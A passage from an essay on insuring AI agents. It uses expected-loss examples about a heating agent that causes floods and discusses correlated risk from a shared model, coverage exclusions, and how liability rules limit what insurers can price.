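The same could work for AI agents. Suppose the heating agent has a 1 in 50 chance each year of causing a $2 million flood, so the expected annual loss is $40,000. If a fixed minimum temperature cuts the chance to 1 in 200, the expected loss falls to $10,000, and the insurer can offer a discount of up to $30,000. The manager saves money every year by adding the safeguard, whereas a lawsuit would give the manager a reason to add it only after a flood. An insurer can also require logs or spending caps without waiting for Congress.

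An insurer needs to know how often AI-related losses happen and how large they are. Boiler inspectors could learn from decades of explosions in similar machines, but AI models change often and their developers publish few safety tests. Insurance Business cites a survey in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-related losses. That figure shows such losses are happening, but not their frequency or size.

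Losses are also harder to insure when many customers use the same model, because one fault can affect them all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 property managers for $2 million each, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of a flood each year. The insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $20 million, which it can plan for. If all the managers use the same model and a faulty update turns off the heating everywhere during a cold week, the claims could reach $2 billion. An insurer that cannot rule this out may reasonably refuse to offer coverage at any price.

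CSIS calls the present pattern "regulating by withdrawal" and argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. That is probably true of companies whose lenders or large customers insist on specific AI cover. Other companies can carry on, because no general US law requires insurance for AI agents. A customer who checks only that the property manager has a liability policy may never notice the exclusion. The manager then keeps the agent running, and the laboratory next door unknowingly takes on $1.3 million of risk.

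Even with better data, liability premiums would give a company little reason to prevent harm it isn't legally required to pay for, because premiums reflect what the insured company is likely to owe. For example, if a careful hosting company isn't liable when an AI agent deletes customers' records, its insurer has little reason to charge more for an agent that does so often. Insurers could price those accidents only if legislatures or courts first made someone liable for them.
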